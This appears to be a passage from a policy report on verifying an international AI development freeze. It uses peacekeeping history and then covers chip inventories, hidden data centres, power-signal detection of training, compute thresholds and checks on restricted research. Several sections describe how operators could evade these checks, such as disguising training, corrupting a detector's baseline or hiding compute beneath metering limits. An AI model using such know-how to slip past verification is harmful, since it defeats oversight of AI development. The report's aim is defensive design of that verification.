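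There is less research on what happens after peacekeepers leave. Sambanis, in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of United Nations Peace Operations* (2008), found a robust short-term benefit that persisted afterwards but faded. Replacing one force with another is even harder to study statistically, because there have been few replacements and each had its own causes, so the Sinai sequence is probably more informative on that question than any regression.

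Sceptics raise a different objection, that a successful truce may remove the pressure to reach a settlement. The essay *Peacekeeping: A Barrier to Durable Peace?* calls the hope that peacekeepers make a settlement easier "wishful thinking more than reality". Cyprus fits this view, as UN soldiers have been there since 1964 and the island is still divided. The objection has less force against an AI freeze, whose main purpose is to gain time for safety research. It would matter if the two governments stopped negotiating a permanent arrangement because they were comfortable with the temporary one, while the response window kept shrinking in the way Gan's model describes.

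### The interim force in Lebanon

The United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has remained in place since 1978 despite its interim status. The Security Council created it after an Israeli invasion to confirm Israel's withdrawal and help the Lebanese government regain control of the south. After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, an armed group backed by Iran, the Council expanded UNIFIL's task in Resolution 1701 to include monitoring the end of the fighting and supporting the Lebanese army in a zone between the Litani River and the Blue Line, which the UN drew to mark Israel's withdrawal. Only the Lebanese state and the UN were supposed to have weapons there.

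Hezbollah armed itself in the zone anyway. According to Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal*, the Israeli army reported in November 2026 that it had found weapons stockpiles and other military infrastructure 100 to 250 metres from UN positions. UNIFIL's commander said in an interview, "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah" (Naharnet, *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan*, 2026). The peacekeepers say in their defence that they helped keep the area calm for 17 years before the regional war began in 2023.

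Both accounts are plausible. A peacekeeping force that monitors a truce with the parties' consent can reduce clashes along the ceasefire line while one side prepares for war behind it, and outsiders may mistake the calm for compliance.

In August 2025 the Security Council voted unanimously to extend UNIFIL's mandate for a final time, to 31 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025). The United States and Israel had pressed for an end to the mission. The Council set the end date before anyone had designed a successor, and the same resolution, quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025), asked the Secretary-General to propose by 1 June 2026 options for what should follow.

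War resumed in the meantime when Hezbollah fired on Israel on 2 March 2026. Israel answered with large air strikes and a new invasion, and by November it was occupying large parts of southern Lebanon. The United Nations' *Letter dated 1 June 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026) proposes three possible forces, each working alongside a stronger UN political office.

| | Largest option | Middle option | Smallest option |
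|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed observers | 350 | 285 | 215 |
| Infantry and reserves to protect them | 3,700 | 1,950 | 1,250 |
| All uniformed personnel | about 5,525 | about 3,370 | about 1,980 |
| Direct watch on the Blue Line | About two-thirds from fixed posts, the rest by patrols and temporary posts | Part of the line | Key points, with patrols a few kilometres north |
| Ability to step between the armies | Yes | Limited | None |

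Even the largest force would need cameras, radar, drones or satellite images to watch the line continuously. In every option, observers make up only 6 to 11 per cent of the uniformed personnel, and most of the others protect or support them. AI inspectors in an ordinary data centre would not need infantry battalions, so an inspectorate of a few hundred people could spend far more of its budget on inspecting.

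A month later the Council still had not discussed the options, as Security Council Report (2026) noted, although some members were apparently consulting informally. By late November there was no plan. Lebanon wanted the UN to stay. American officials suggested a civilian force or a private contractor, which Lebanon opposed. Hezbollah said it would accept another UN force but not a contractor. Israel wanted its army to deal directly with the Lebanese army, which Lebanon also rejected.

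The American idea has a precedent in the Sinai Field Mission, which was civilian and mostly run by a contractor. But Egypt and Israel had both accepted the Americans in the Sinai, and each controlled its own army. In Lebanon, the government that would sign an agreement does not control the group that has the weapons. Under a framework the United States, Israel and Lebanon agreed to in June 2026, "any verifier must be approved by both Israel and Lebanon", a State Department spokesperson told JNS in *France circulating resolution to keep UNIFIL in Lebanon*. That rule makes a verifier more acceptable once it is in place, but it also lets either country block any appointment.

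France tried to fill the gap without calling it an extension. The National's *France proposes plan to keep peacekeepers in Lebanon* (2026), published on 4 December, describes a draft resolution that would withdraw the force in stages and begin winding up the mission by the end of 2027. During the withdrawal, peacekeepers would keep monitoring Resolution 1701 and the June framework, and keep the two armies in contact. A UN diplomat told the newspaper that Washington would not accept an extension or any extra cost, and that the draft met both conditions. The Council had to agree before 20 December. Israel was a major obstacle because it wanted no UN presence on its border.

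In an unofficial Arabic translation published by Lebanon24, the draft makes these tasks secondary, and the force would do them only as far as its shrinking capacity allowed. Monitoring would therefore weaken each month as soldiers went home, even if the Council adopted the draft.

Without a new resolution, peacekeepers in Lebanon would lose their authority to patrol and to monitor the ceasefire generally at midnight on 31 December, according to Libnanews' *UNIFIL*. They could still protect UN staff, watch the surroundings of their own positions and help with humanitarian aid. About 7,500 soldiers would still be in the country. UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31* adds that the force must return its positions to the Lebanese authorities, but that most are in areas where Israeli troops are present and the Lebanese army is not. Some handovers may therefore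 be only formal.

One possible stopgap is to expand the UN's unarmed truce observers, who already work in Lebanon. A serious flaw is that these observers would need new protection and logistics once UNIFIL was gone, as the Secretary-General warns in the letter. The Field Mission could take over in the Sinai partly because it had its own base, staff and equipment. A backup monitor for an AI truce would likewise need its own access rights and copy of the records.

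### A force strong enough to compel

Israel complains that UNIFIL watched Hezbollah rearm and did nothing to stop it. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union briefly endorsed, at least on paper, an international force with the power to intervene. On 20 September, less than three weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, the American and Soviet negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, published joint principles for general and complete disarmament. States would disarm in stages under an international disarmament organisation, whose inspectors would have unrestricted access "without veto". Countries would also supply the UN with a peace force able to deter or suppress any use of arms that violated the UN's principles.

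McCloy and Zorin could not agree on which weapons the inspectors would count. McCloy wanted them to verify the weapons each country kept as well as the ones it destroyed, since a country could otherwise destroy 100 missiles in public and keep 500 more hidden. Zorin said that inspecting retained weapons before disarmament was complete would amount to spying. McCloy left the point out of the joint text and put it in a separate letter. The same dispute could arise over AI chips, since a party might show inspectors the chips it had shut down but refuse to show them the ones it was still using.

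The American plan, *Freedom from War* (1961), gave the force a larger role. Kennedy presented it to the General Assembly on 25 September. The peace force would be set up in the second of three stages and strengthened in the third until no state had the military power to challenge it. Soviet proposals the next year kept the contingents under national control until they were needed and divided the command among the Western, socialist and neutral blocs.

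The economist Thomas Schelling asked what such a force would do. His essay *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) starts from the fact that a disarmed country still knows how to make weapons. Any serious crisis would therefore begin with a race to rearm, and peace would depend on whether the country that started first could win. This is close to the breakout problem in Gan's model.

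In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), Schelling considered how an international force might stop a country that had started rearming. To stop the United States or the Soviet Union, the force would have to occupy much of the country, destroy its factories or threaten it with something terrible. Occupation would need an enormous army. Nuclear weapons would be cheaper, but they would give the force's commanders, or whoever captured its headquarters, the power to destroy any country.

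To compel a great power, a peacekeeping force must be stronger than anything that power can assemble before the force defeats it. A force that strong would also leave the power unable to defend itself if the force were misused. Disarmament does not solve this problem, because it lowers both the strength the force needs and the strength the power has to defend itself.

One reply from supporters of an international force was to regulate its makeup. In *World Peace through World Law* (1958), Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a standing force of hundreds of thousands of volunteers, drawn mainly from smaller countries, under civilian control and with limits on how many could come from any one country. These rules make a takeover by one state less likely, but they do not protect against a legal order that a great power considers unjust, and a recruitment rule is unlikely to persuade a government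 to give up its nuclear arsenal.

Shared command, as in the Soviet proposals, has the opposite weakness. If each bloc can veto an order, the force is safe but cannot act against any bloc. Each additional restriction on the force's use also gives a potential violator another reason to think it will not be used.

A more modest reply is that the force could act as a tripwire rather than compel compliance. It would be too weak to win a fight but hard to remove without everyone noticing, and national governments would deter violations with the power they kept. This seems the most realistic version for a truce between great powers, and it fits what happened in the Sinai.

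Schelling had himself proposed something similar in *Arms Control: Proposal for a Special Surveillance Force* (1960). Observers would be stationed in each superpower's territory, with vehicles and communications ready. During a crisis, a government could invite them to its bases to prove that it was not preparing an attack. Such a force needs no ability to fight. It helps a government that wants to be believed, and the other side could also learn something from a refusal to use it. However, a government planning a surprise attack might cooperate until the last moment.

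### What carries over to two great powers

Any plan to police the United States and China by force faces Schelling's dilemma, because both countries have nuclear weapons and neither would disarm to make an AI truce enforceable. An interim body could therefore have guards for its buildings, but it could not force either country to stop its AI programme.

The reassurance that peacekeepers provide carries over to an AI freeze much better, especially if the race is a stag hunt. Without using force, observers can also calm a government alarmed by an ambiguous event, such as a sudden jump in a data centre's power use. The MFO's rule that observers must check within 48 hours of a request would suit such events well, because a large training run would probably still be under way when they arrived.

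Peacekeepers' effect on incentives carries over less well to an AI truce. In the Sinai, the United States could reward both sides and was far stronger than either. No outside power has that position over both the United States and China, so the two rivals would have to provide most of the benefits of keeping the truce and most of the threat against breaking it. This is a strong reason not to apply Fortna's 55 per cent to an AI truce. The figure comes from civil wars, in which outsiders were often much richer and better armed than the people they were watching.

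The peacekeeping practice of separating the two sides has almost no equivalent in an AI capability freeze. A buffer zone works because tanks take time to cross it and observers can see them coming. Two AI research programmes on different continents have no such zone between them, and moving them further apart would not slow either one down.

Placing the body under the Security Council would be awkward. Both governments have a veto there, and so does Russia, which might block a renewal of the mandate for reasons of its own, as the Soviet Union did in 1979. Creating the body through a treaty between the parties, open to other states, would avoid this. The MFO has operated for decades without a UN mandate, which suggests that such a body could too.

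Neither government should be able to end the body's legal mandate alone, but no clause would keep inspectors inside an American or Chinese data centre if the host wanted them out. An exit rule is useful in practice because it gives warning. Egypt dismissed UNEF 18 days before the 1967 war. In Gan's model, a country that needs a month to restart its work could not respond in that time, so it would need either a longer notice period, with inspectors staying until it ended, or a programme it could restart faster.

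## Counting AI chips and checking what they are used for

Observers can check a suspicious data centre within 48 hours only if they know it exists. An interim body would therefore begin with an inventory of AI chips. It would then have to find out whether those chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a better model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into finding the chips that already exist, tracking new chips from the factory into monitored buildings, and preventing forbidden work inside those buildings. The paper compares eight proposals for AI agreements, including MIRI's, and finds that they concentrate on the monitored buildings. Two contain no measure for finding hidden chips, so they would cover only the chips that governments chose to declare.

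### Building the inventory

A chip count would naturally start with sales records, because outsiders can use them to identify the owners of most chips without entering a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

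A monitor may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The buildings Epoch has identified house only 15 per cent of the chips, about 3 million, although it looked only for large sites. In a truce between the United States and China, the 1.12 million Chinese chips would be a particular problem, because public records don't show which companies hold them and a monitor would have little to check a Chinese declaration against.

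Governments would declare most of the chips in the inventory, and the body would compare these declarations with other records. Customs data can help expose the countries through which smugglers route chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of monitoring and control on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts customs data analysis in the first category.

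Physical inspections are also in the top group. They are easier if the chips are in a few places, so *Article V* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, which is closely related to MIRI's, would gather them in declared facilities. Inspectors could then check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a company had secretly removed 1 per cent of its declared chips, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But this only checks declared chips, and the chips that matter most may never have been declared.

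Timing signals could also help to verify where some chips are. A server at a known address sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and rates the software version as near-term because Nvidia's H100 already contains suitable security hardware. The method reveals little about the owner's business. But a chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged or hidden, and someone would have to check in person.

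New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Monitors at a handful of factories could record each chip as it left and follow it to a declared site. Once that worked, the stock of hidden chips could hardly grow, so the body's search for them would be hardest at the start of its mandate.

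The chip rules in Plan A would probably not make chips much more expensive. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that they would raise prices by a few per cent. It notes that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, so a month or two of falling prices would offset the increase.

### Looking for hidden data centres

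A large data centre is recognisable from a satellite mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The site fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual.

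Smaller sites are harder to identify by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, an automated classifier for satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

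Electricity records have a similar limit. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use that much electricity. The body would also need electricity companies to cooperate, and Ansari found no published study of how often such records would lead inspectors to suspect an innocent site.

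The next table compares what outsiders can see with what the chips could do. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders can see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Obvious, and difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually recognisable if nobody conceals it | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
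| 1,000 | 1 MW | Resembles a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A government that deliberately concealed a site could probably hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of the records, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

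The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study using public images, so intelligence agencies may do much better. Whistleblowers could help too, although a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

### How many uncounted chips are too many

A run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or 29 days on 1,000 chips, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

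Even an excellent inventory, covering 98.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, would leave out about 303,000, roughly three times the 100,000 or so that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the missing chips were all H100-equivalents in one cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 hours.

The number of missing chips the parties could tolerate depends on the compute threshold and on how long they want a hidden run to take. One sensible standard is a year, about as long as the response window at the start of a truce in Gan's main example. The essay *AI Breakout Time*, on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes designing an AI pause around the time a breakout would take, using the 2015 Iran agreement as a model.

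| Compute threshold (FLOP) | Time for 303,000 chips to reach it | Chips that would need a year | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.3 hours | 79 | 0.0004% |
| 10^25 | 23 hours | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 | 9.5 days | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 | 95 days | 79,000 | 0.4% |

By this standard, a 98.5 per cent inventory is inadequate at every threshold in the table. To enforce the MIRI limit, monitors could lose track of only about four chips in a million, and no inventory will ever be that complete. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is more realistic, because the 7,900 chips that monitors could miss under it would form a site only slightly smaller than those satellites can detect.

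These figures are too pessimistic in one respect. They are based on the assumption that one party controls all the missing chips and has connected them, but most of the untraced chips probably belong to many small owners. Companies have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections. According to Ansari, however, those models had at most 10 billion weights, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models. So the body should worry less about the percentage of chips it has missed than about the largest number that one government could bring together.

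Exceeding MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would not by itself give a country a decisive lead, since DeepSeek-R1 was already above it in 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips does about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. A run that gave a country a decisive lead would therefore probably be hundreds of times larger than the limit, at least until better algorithms reduced the computation needed. An interim body could apply a strict limit inside declared sites, where inspectors can examine individual runs, and promise to detect only much larger runs elsewhere.

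Governments have some experience setting compute thresholds but little checking whether developers comply with them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures. The thresholds in treaty proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's proposal to an absolute limit of 10^27 in two others.

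A single limit per run is also easy to get around. A developer can split a large run across several cloud companies, so the body would have to combine the records of all of them. A developer can also use an existing large model to train a smaller one, giving it much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

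### What a chip's power supply reveals

After a forbidden training run ends, the chips look the same as before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with uranium, whose enrichment level inspectors can measure. However, a working chip's electric current reveals a good deal about what it is doing.

In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested ways of recognising AI training against an operator trying to evade them. Gargiulo and Kulp published such a test that September in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained models, ran models or did unrelated work. Their software distinguished these three uses with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out because it regularly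 pauses to update the weights, which changes the current in a way that ordinary use does not.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

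In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, using a detector that learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. That suits a freeze, because inspectors don't have to guess how a cheater will disguise training. During a day of testing, the detector caught all 188 training sessions hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

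Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's test model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in a site of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. A large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors might safely ignore isolated ones, but someone would have to test that on a real cluster.

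This method also depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work from which the detector learns what is normal. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make those recordings, the detector can learn to accept training as normal. It then misses later training without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors can test the detector by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption. An interim body should make its own recordings, because any it inherited from its predecessor could already be corrupted.

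Current readings can also leak secrets, since researchers have used similar signals to work out the design of AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked nearly as well with readings taken 256 times less often, so inspectors could probably use a cruder sensor that reveals less. Inspectors would still need physical access to the machines, and probably a permanent presence on site.

### Why a meter cannot measure hidden work

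Recognising training is different from measuring how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely with the numbers a chip handles and how the chip runs, so an electricity meter is not a reliable measure of computation. An operator can do the declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and use the remainder for hidden work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide this way. Let D be the amount of declared work, r_high and r_low the most and least energy that each declared operation might use, and r_hidden the least energy a hidden operation might use. If inspectors know exactly how much power goes to cooling and other overheads, then

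hidden work ≤ D × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden.

As an invented example, suppose the declared work fills half the machine's capacity and uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses at least 0.5. The limit on hidden work is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5, or half the machine's capacity. Uncertainty about the overheads raises this limit. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which sometimes gives a lower limit.

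Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that inspectors with only a meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. In a deliberate attempt to evade the meter, they hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 times when inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose every other restriction in the study.

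Even a fraction of 0.059 allows a lot of hidden computing in a large data centre. If that fraction applied to a site of 100,000 H100s, and an operator could reach the limit, the hidden work would add up to 10^24 FLOP in about two days, but would take more than six months to reach 10^26. Metering is therefore more useful for enforcing a loose threshold than a strict one.

### Re-running declared work

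Kimpson and colleagues assume the declared work took place, which inspectors would have to check separately. The operator would tell the inspectors what each group of chips was doing and save copies of the model's weights at intervals. It would also send them a "hash" of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later, the inspectors would choose part of the work, obtain its data, and repeat it on a machine both sides trusted. Their results should match the operator's, apart from small differences that can arise between types of hardware.

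This would catch a developer that described a large training run as a small one. It would not detect work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time, for instance with electrical current sensors. To check ordinary use, they could rerun a sample of customers' questions and compare the answers with the originals.

This method sacrifices more secrecy than any other here, because the trusted machine has to hold the model's weights and some of its training data. The two governments could build a neutral computing cluster for this purpose, but each would worry that the other had tampered with it. Ansari says the procedures for checking training this way still need research.

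Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need to share the weights, because they let an operator show mathematically that it ran a particular model without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the operator has to compute the cryptographic commitment to the weights only once, since they stay the same from one question to the next. That suits a freeze, which keeps models fixed for months. But such proofs are still far too inefficient for large training runs, and Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a hollow substitute for a model can pass some proofs with little computation.

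### Watching what enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of little use if nobody can get the finished model out of the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a tap to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would store hashes of the data rather than the data itself. An inspector could later pick a hash and demand the original data, which the operator would send to a secure facility for checking. If the operator sent different data, its hash would not match the stored one.

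The design also includes a gateway to block subtler signals, such as messages hidden in the timing of the data. The design does not rely on a processor that both sides would have to trust, which helps when rivals suspect each other's chips. Inspectors would see only the data they asked for, and only inside the secure facility.

Taps would not detect a model that was used only inside the building or carried out on a disk, so guards and searches would still be necessary. Cankaya and colleagues have so far published only a design, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

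Each of these methods leaves a gap that another might fill. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, describes verification that uses inspectors, cameras, and devices on and around the chips.

### Limiting what chips can do

Another approach is to make forbidden work impractical. Thousands of chips training a large model together must constantly exchange data, whereas a small group can run a trained model for customers on its own. *Article VII* of the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It would therefore allow limits on how much data chips can exchange and how quickly. One proposal would let chips communicate freely within an approved group but limit traffic beyond it to less than one gigabyte a second.

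Inspectors can check slower links with very little loss of secrecy, because they have to see the cables but not the data. Ansari thinks limits on external equipment could be ready fairly soon but considers limits built into chips speculative. Nobody has worked out which speed would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate work. That speed is also falling, because newer training methods can work with about a hundredth of the usual communication.

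Governments could also require chips that count their own operations or stop working without a valid licence. In one design, about 10,000 small security circuits on each chip would use up an allowance and halt the chip when the allowance ran out. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area. A counter could reveal the total computation without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware.

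Such chips would also have to withstand attacks by a government with its own laboratories. Ansari argues that they don't need to be impossible to break. A state could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. A secret flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

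The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. A freeze would probably be over by then.

### Chips that can only run models

If a chip could run models but not train them, inspectors would care much less about what its owner did with it. Some companies already sell chips designed for running models, but Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that these companies have not usually tried to make the chips bad at training. Some of the chips lack operations that training needs, which might be enough to restrain a domestic company, though a determined government would be harder to stop.

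The strictest version fixes the model's weights in the chip itself. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that each run one model permanently, about ten times as fast as a GPU. *Ankhdjet* (2026) presents free software for designing similar chips, in which the weights exist only in the masks, the templates a factory uses to make the circuits. A new model needs new masks, so an inspector at the factory could learn which models were going into production.

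These "hardwired" chips would suit a capability freeze unusually well, because people could keep using existing models and the owner would have no weights to hand over at each check. If all new chips were hardwired, the stock could also grow during a truce without shortening the response window as it would in Gan's model.

Hardwired chips also have disadvantages. The owner could not fix a dangerous flaw in a model without making new chips. A hardwired chip could also generate text that helped to train another model. And millions of ordinary chips are already in use, so a hardwired chip would improve safety only if it replaced one of them or was made instead of a new one.

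Less rigid designs lose some of the benefit. The chip in *Exstill* (2026) works with only one model architecture, but its owner can load new weights, so it could run a better model trained in secret. The research projects that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes still include a tamper-resistant processor that permits only the operations needed to run models.

### What could be ready in time

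In Gan's main example, a successor to a self-imposed freeze must be working within about five months of the freeze starting. A new body could use most of the methods in Ansari's top group by then if governments immediately gave it staff and access. It could compare declarations with sales, customs and cloud-billing records, count samples of chips at the largest sites, and search satellite images for undeclared sites above 10 megawatts.

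An interim body would have few proven ways to check what the chips were doing. The safest solution at that stage is a crude one, which is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately check. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires owners to do this and inspectors to keep confirming that the chips are off. An interim body could leave enough chips running to serve existing customers and seal the rest. Companies would argue about how many chips their customers needed, but inspectors can confirm that a rack is still sealed much more easily than they can work out what a running one is doing.

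*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This advice is especially relevant to a body with five months to prepare. Engineers could test current sensors and network taps in ordinary data centres before a freeze, since these tests don't require a treaty.

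Within two years, a well-funded body could probably have a register of most large chip holdings, location checks on newer chips, and taps and sensors at the main declared sites. It might also have a neutral cluster to re-run samples of work. These guesses are optimistic because none of the 2026 experiments covered a whole data centre and the best results came from single chips. If the sensors failed at scale, the body would have to keep more chips switched off.

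Ansari cites an estimate that building meters and off-switches into most of the world's chips would take at least five and a half years. There is no reliable estimate of when efficient cryptographic proofs of frontier training will be available. Neither would help monitors find a concealed site of a few thousand older chips, so the body would still depend on intelligence agencies and people willing to report such a site.

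## Checking that restricted research has stopped

Even if an interim body located every AI chip, a fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models each year as algorithms and training data improved. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would, after three years, match a run 27 times as large (2.7 × 10^25 FLOP) done when the limit took effect.

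Nobody knows the rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the efficiency of running models improves about threefold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates for running and training models and gets a gain of about 2.5 times, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability, the measure that matters most for a follower.

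| Estimate | Gain a year | Value of a run at the limit after three years | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that don't depend on larger runs | 1.09× | 1.3× | About 50 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 16× | 5 |
| Worked case above | 3× | 27× | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1,000× | 2 |
| MIRI | 60× | 216,000× | 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly, a method it calls "quite unreliable", and gets estimates ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year.

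The first row of the table comes from experiments that give some hope for a chip-based freeze. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Tadepalli calculates from these results that improvements that help equally at any size contributed only about 9 per cent a year. If that is right, a freeze on larger runs would also stop most of the measured progress in algorithms.

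The evidence for that conclusion would be limited, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of the progress. DistilBERT, an early small model trained using a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training computation. Developers could keep using large models to train small ones during a freeze unless the rules also covered training data.

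### What the rules would cover

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) describes 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. The MIRI draft treaty, of which Scher is also first author, divides restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and banned work, which must stop. In the June paper, Scher deliberately doesn't say where the boundary should be. Likely candidates for a ban are research that makes general-purpose systems more capable, perhaps the design of better AI chips, and methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which would help cheats avoid the chip monitors.

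The inspectors would work for a technical body staffed by some of the signatory countries. They would have to watch perhaps tens of thousands of people, although the number ranges from thousands (only technical staff at frontier companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer).

Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if governments made the research a crime. If progress fell in proportion, then after three years at a tenth of the effort, a run at the limit would be worth 1.4 times as much, instead of 27 times. But teams working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so losing nine-tenths of them probably reduces progress by less than nine-tenths. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the figure would be 2.8 times. Even rules that failed to stop some of the research would therefore slow progress a good deal, provided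 that no single rival did most of the research that continued.

### Looking for secret research

Scher thinks whistleblowers, followed by intelligence agencies, would be the most effective means of finding hidden projects, and governments could begin using both immediately. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI body could offer similar rewards, and governments could add asylum for the informant's family. Intelligence agencies could track known specialists and search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

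Inspectors could also interview specialists, with an official from the specialist's own country overseeing the interview to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors a right to question staff, so Scher thinks interviews would be straightforward to introduce. But someone who works on a state's secret programme has a strong reason to lie. Scher ranks lie detectors near the bottom of the methods he considers because scientists have not established that they work for screening, though he thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Sting operations, in which undercover agents try to recruit researchers or rent chips for a fake project, rank last.

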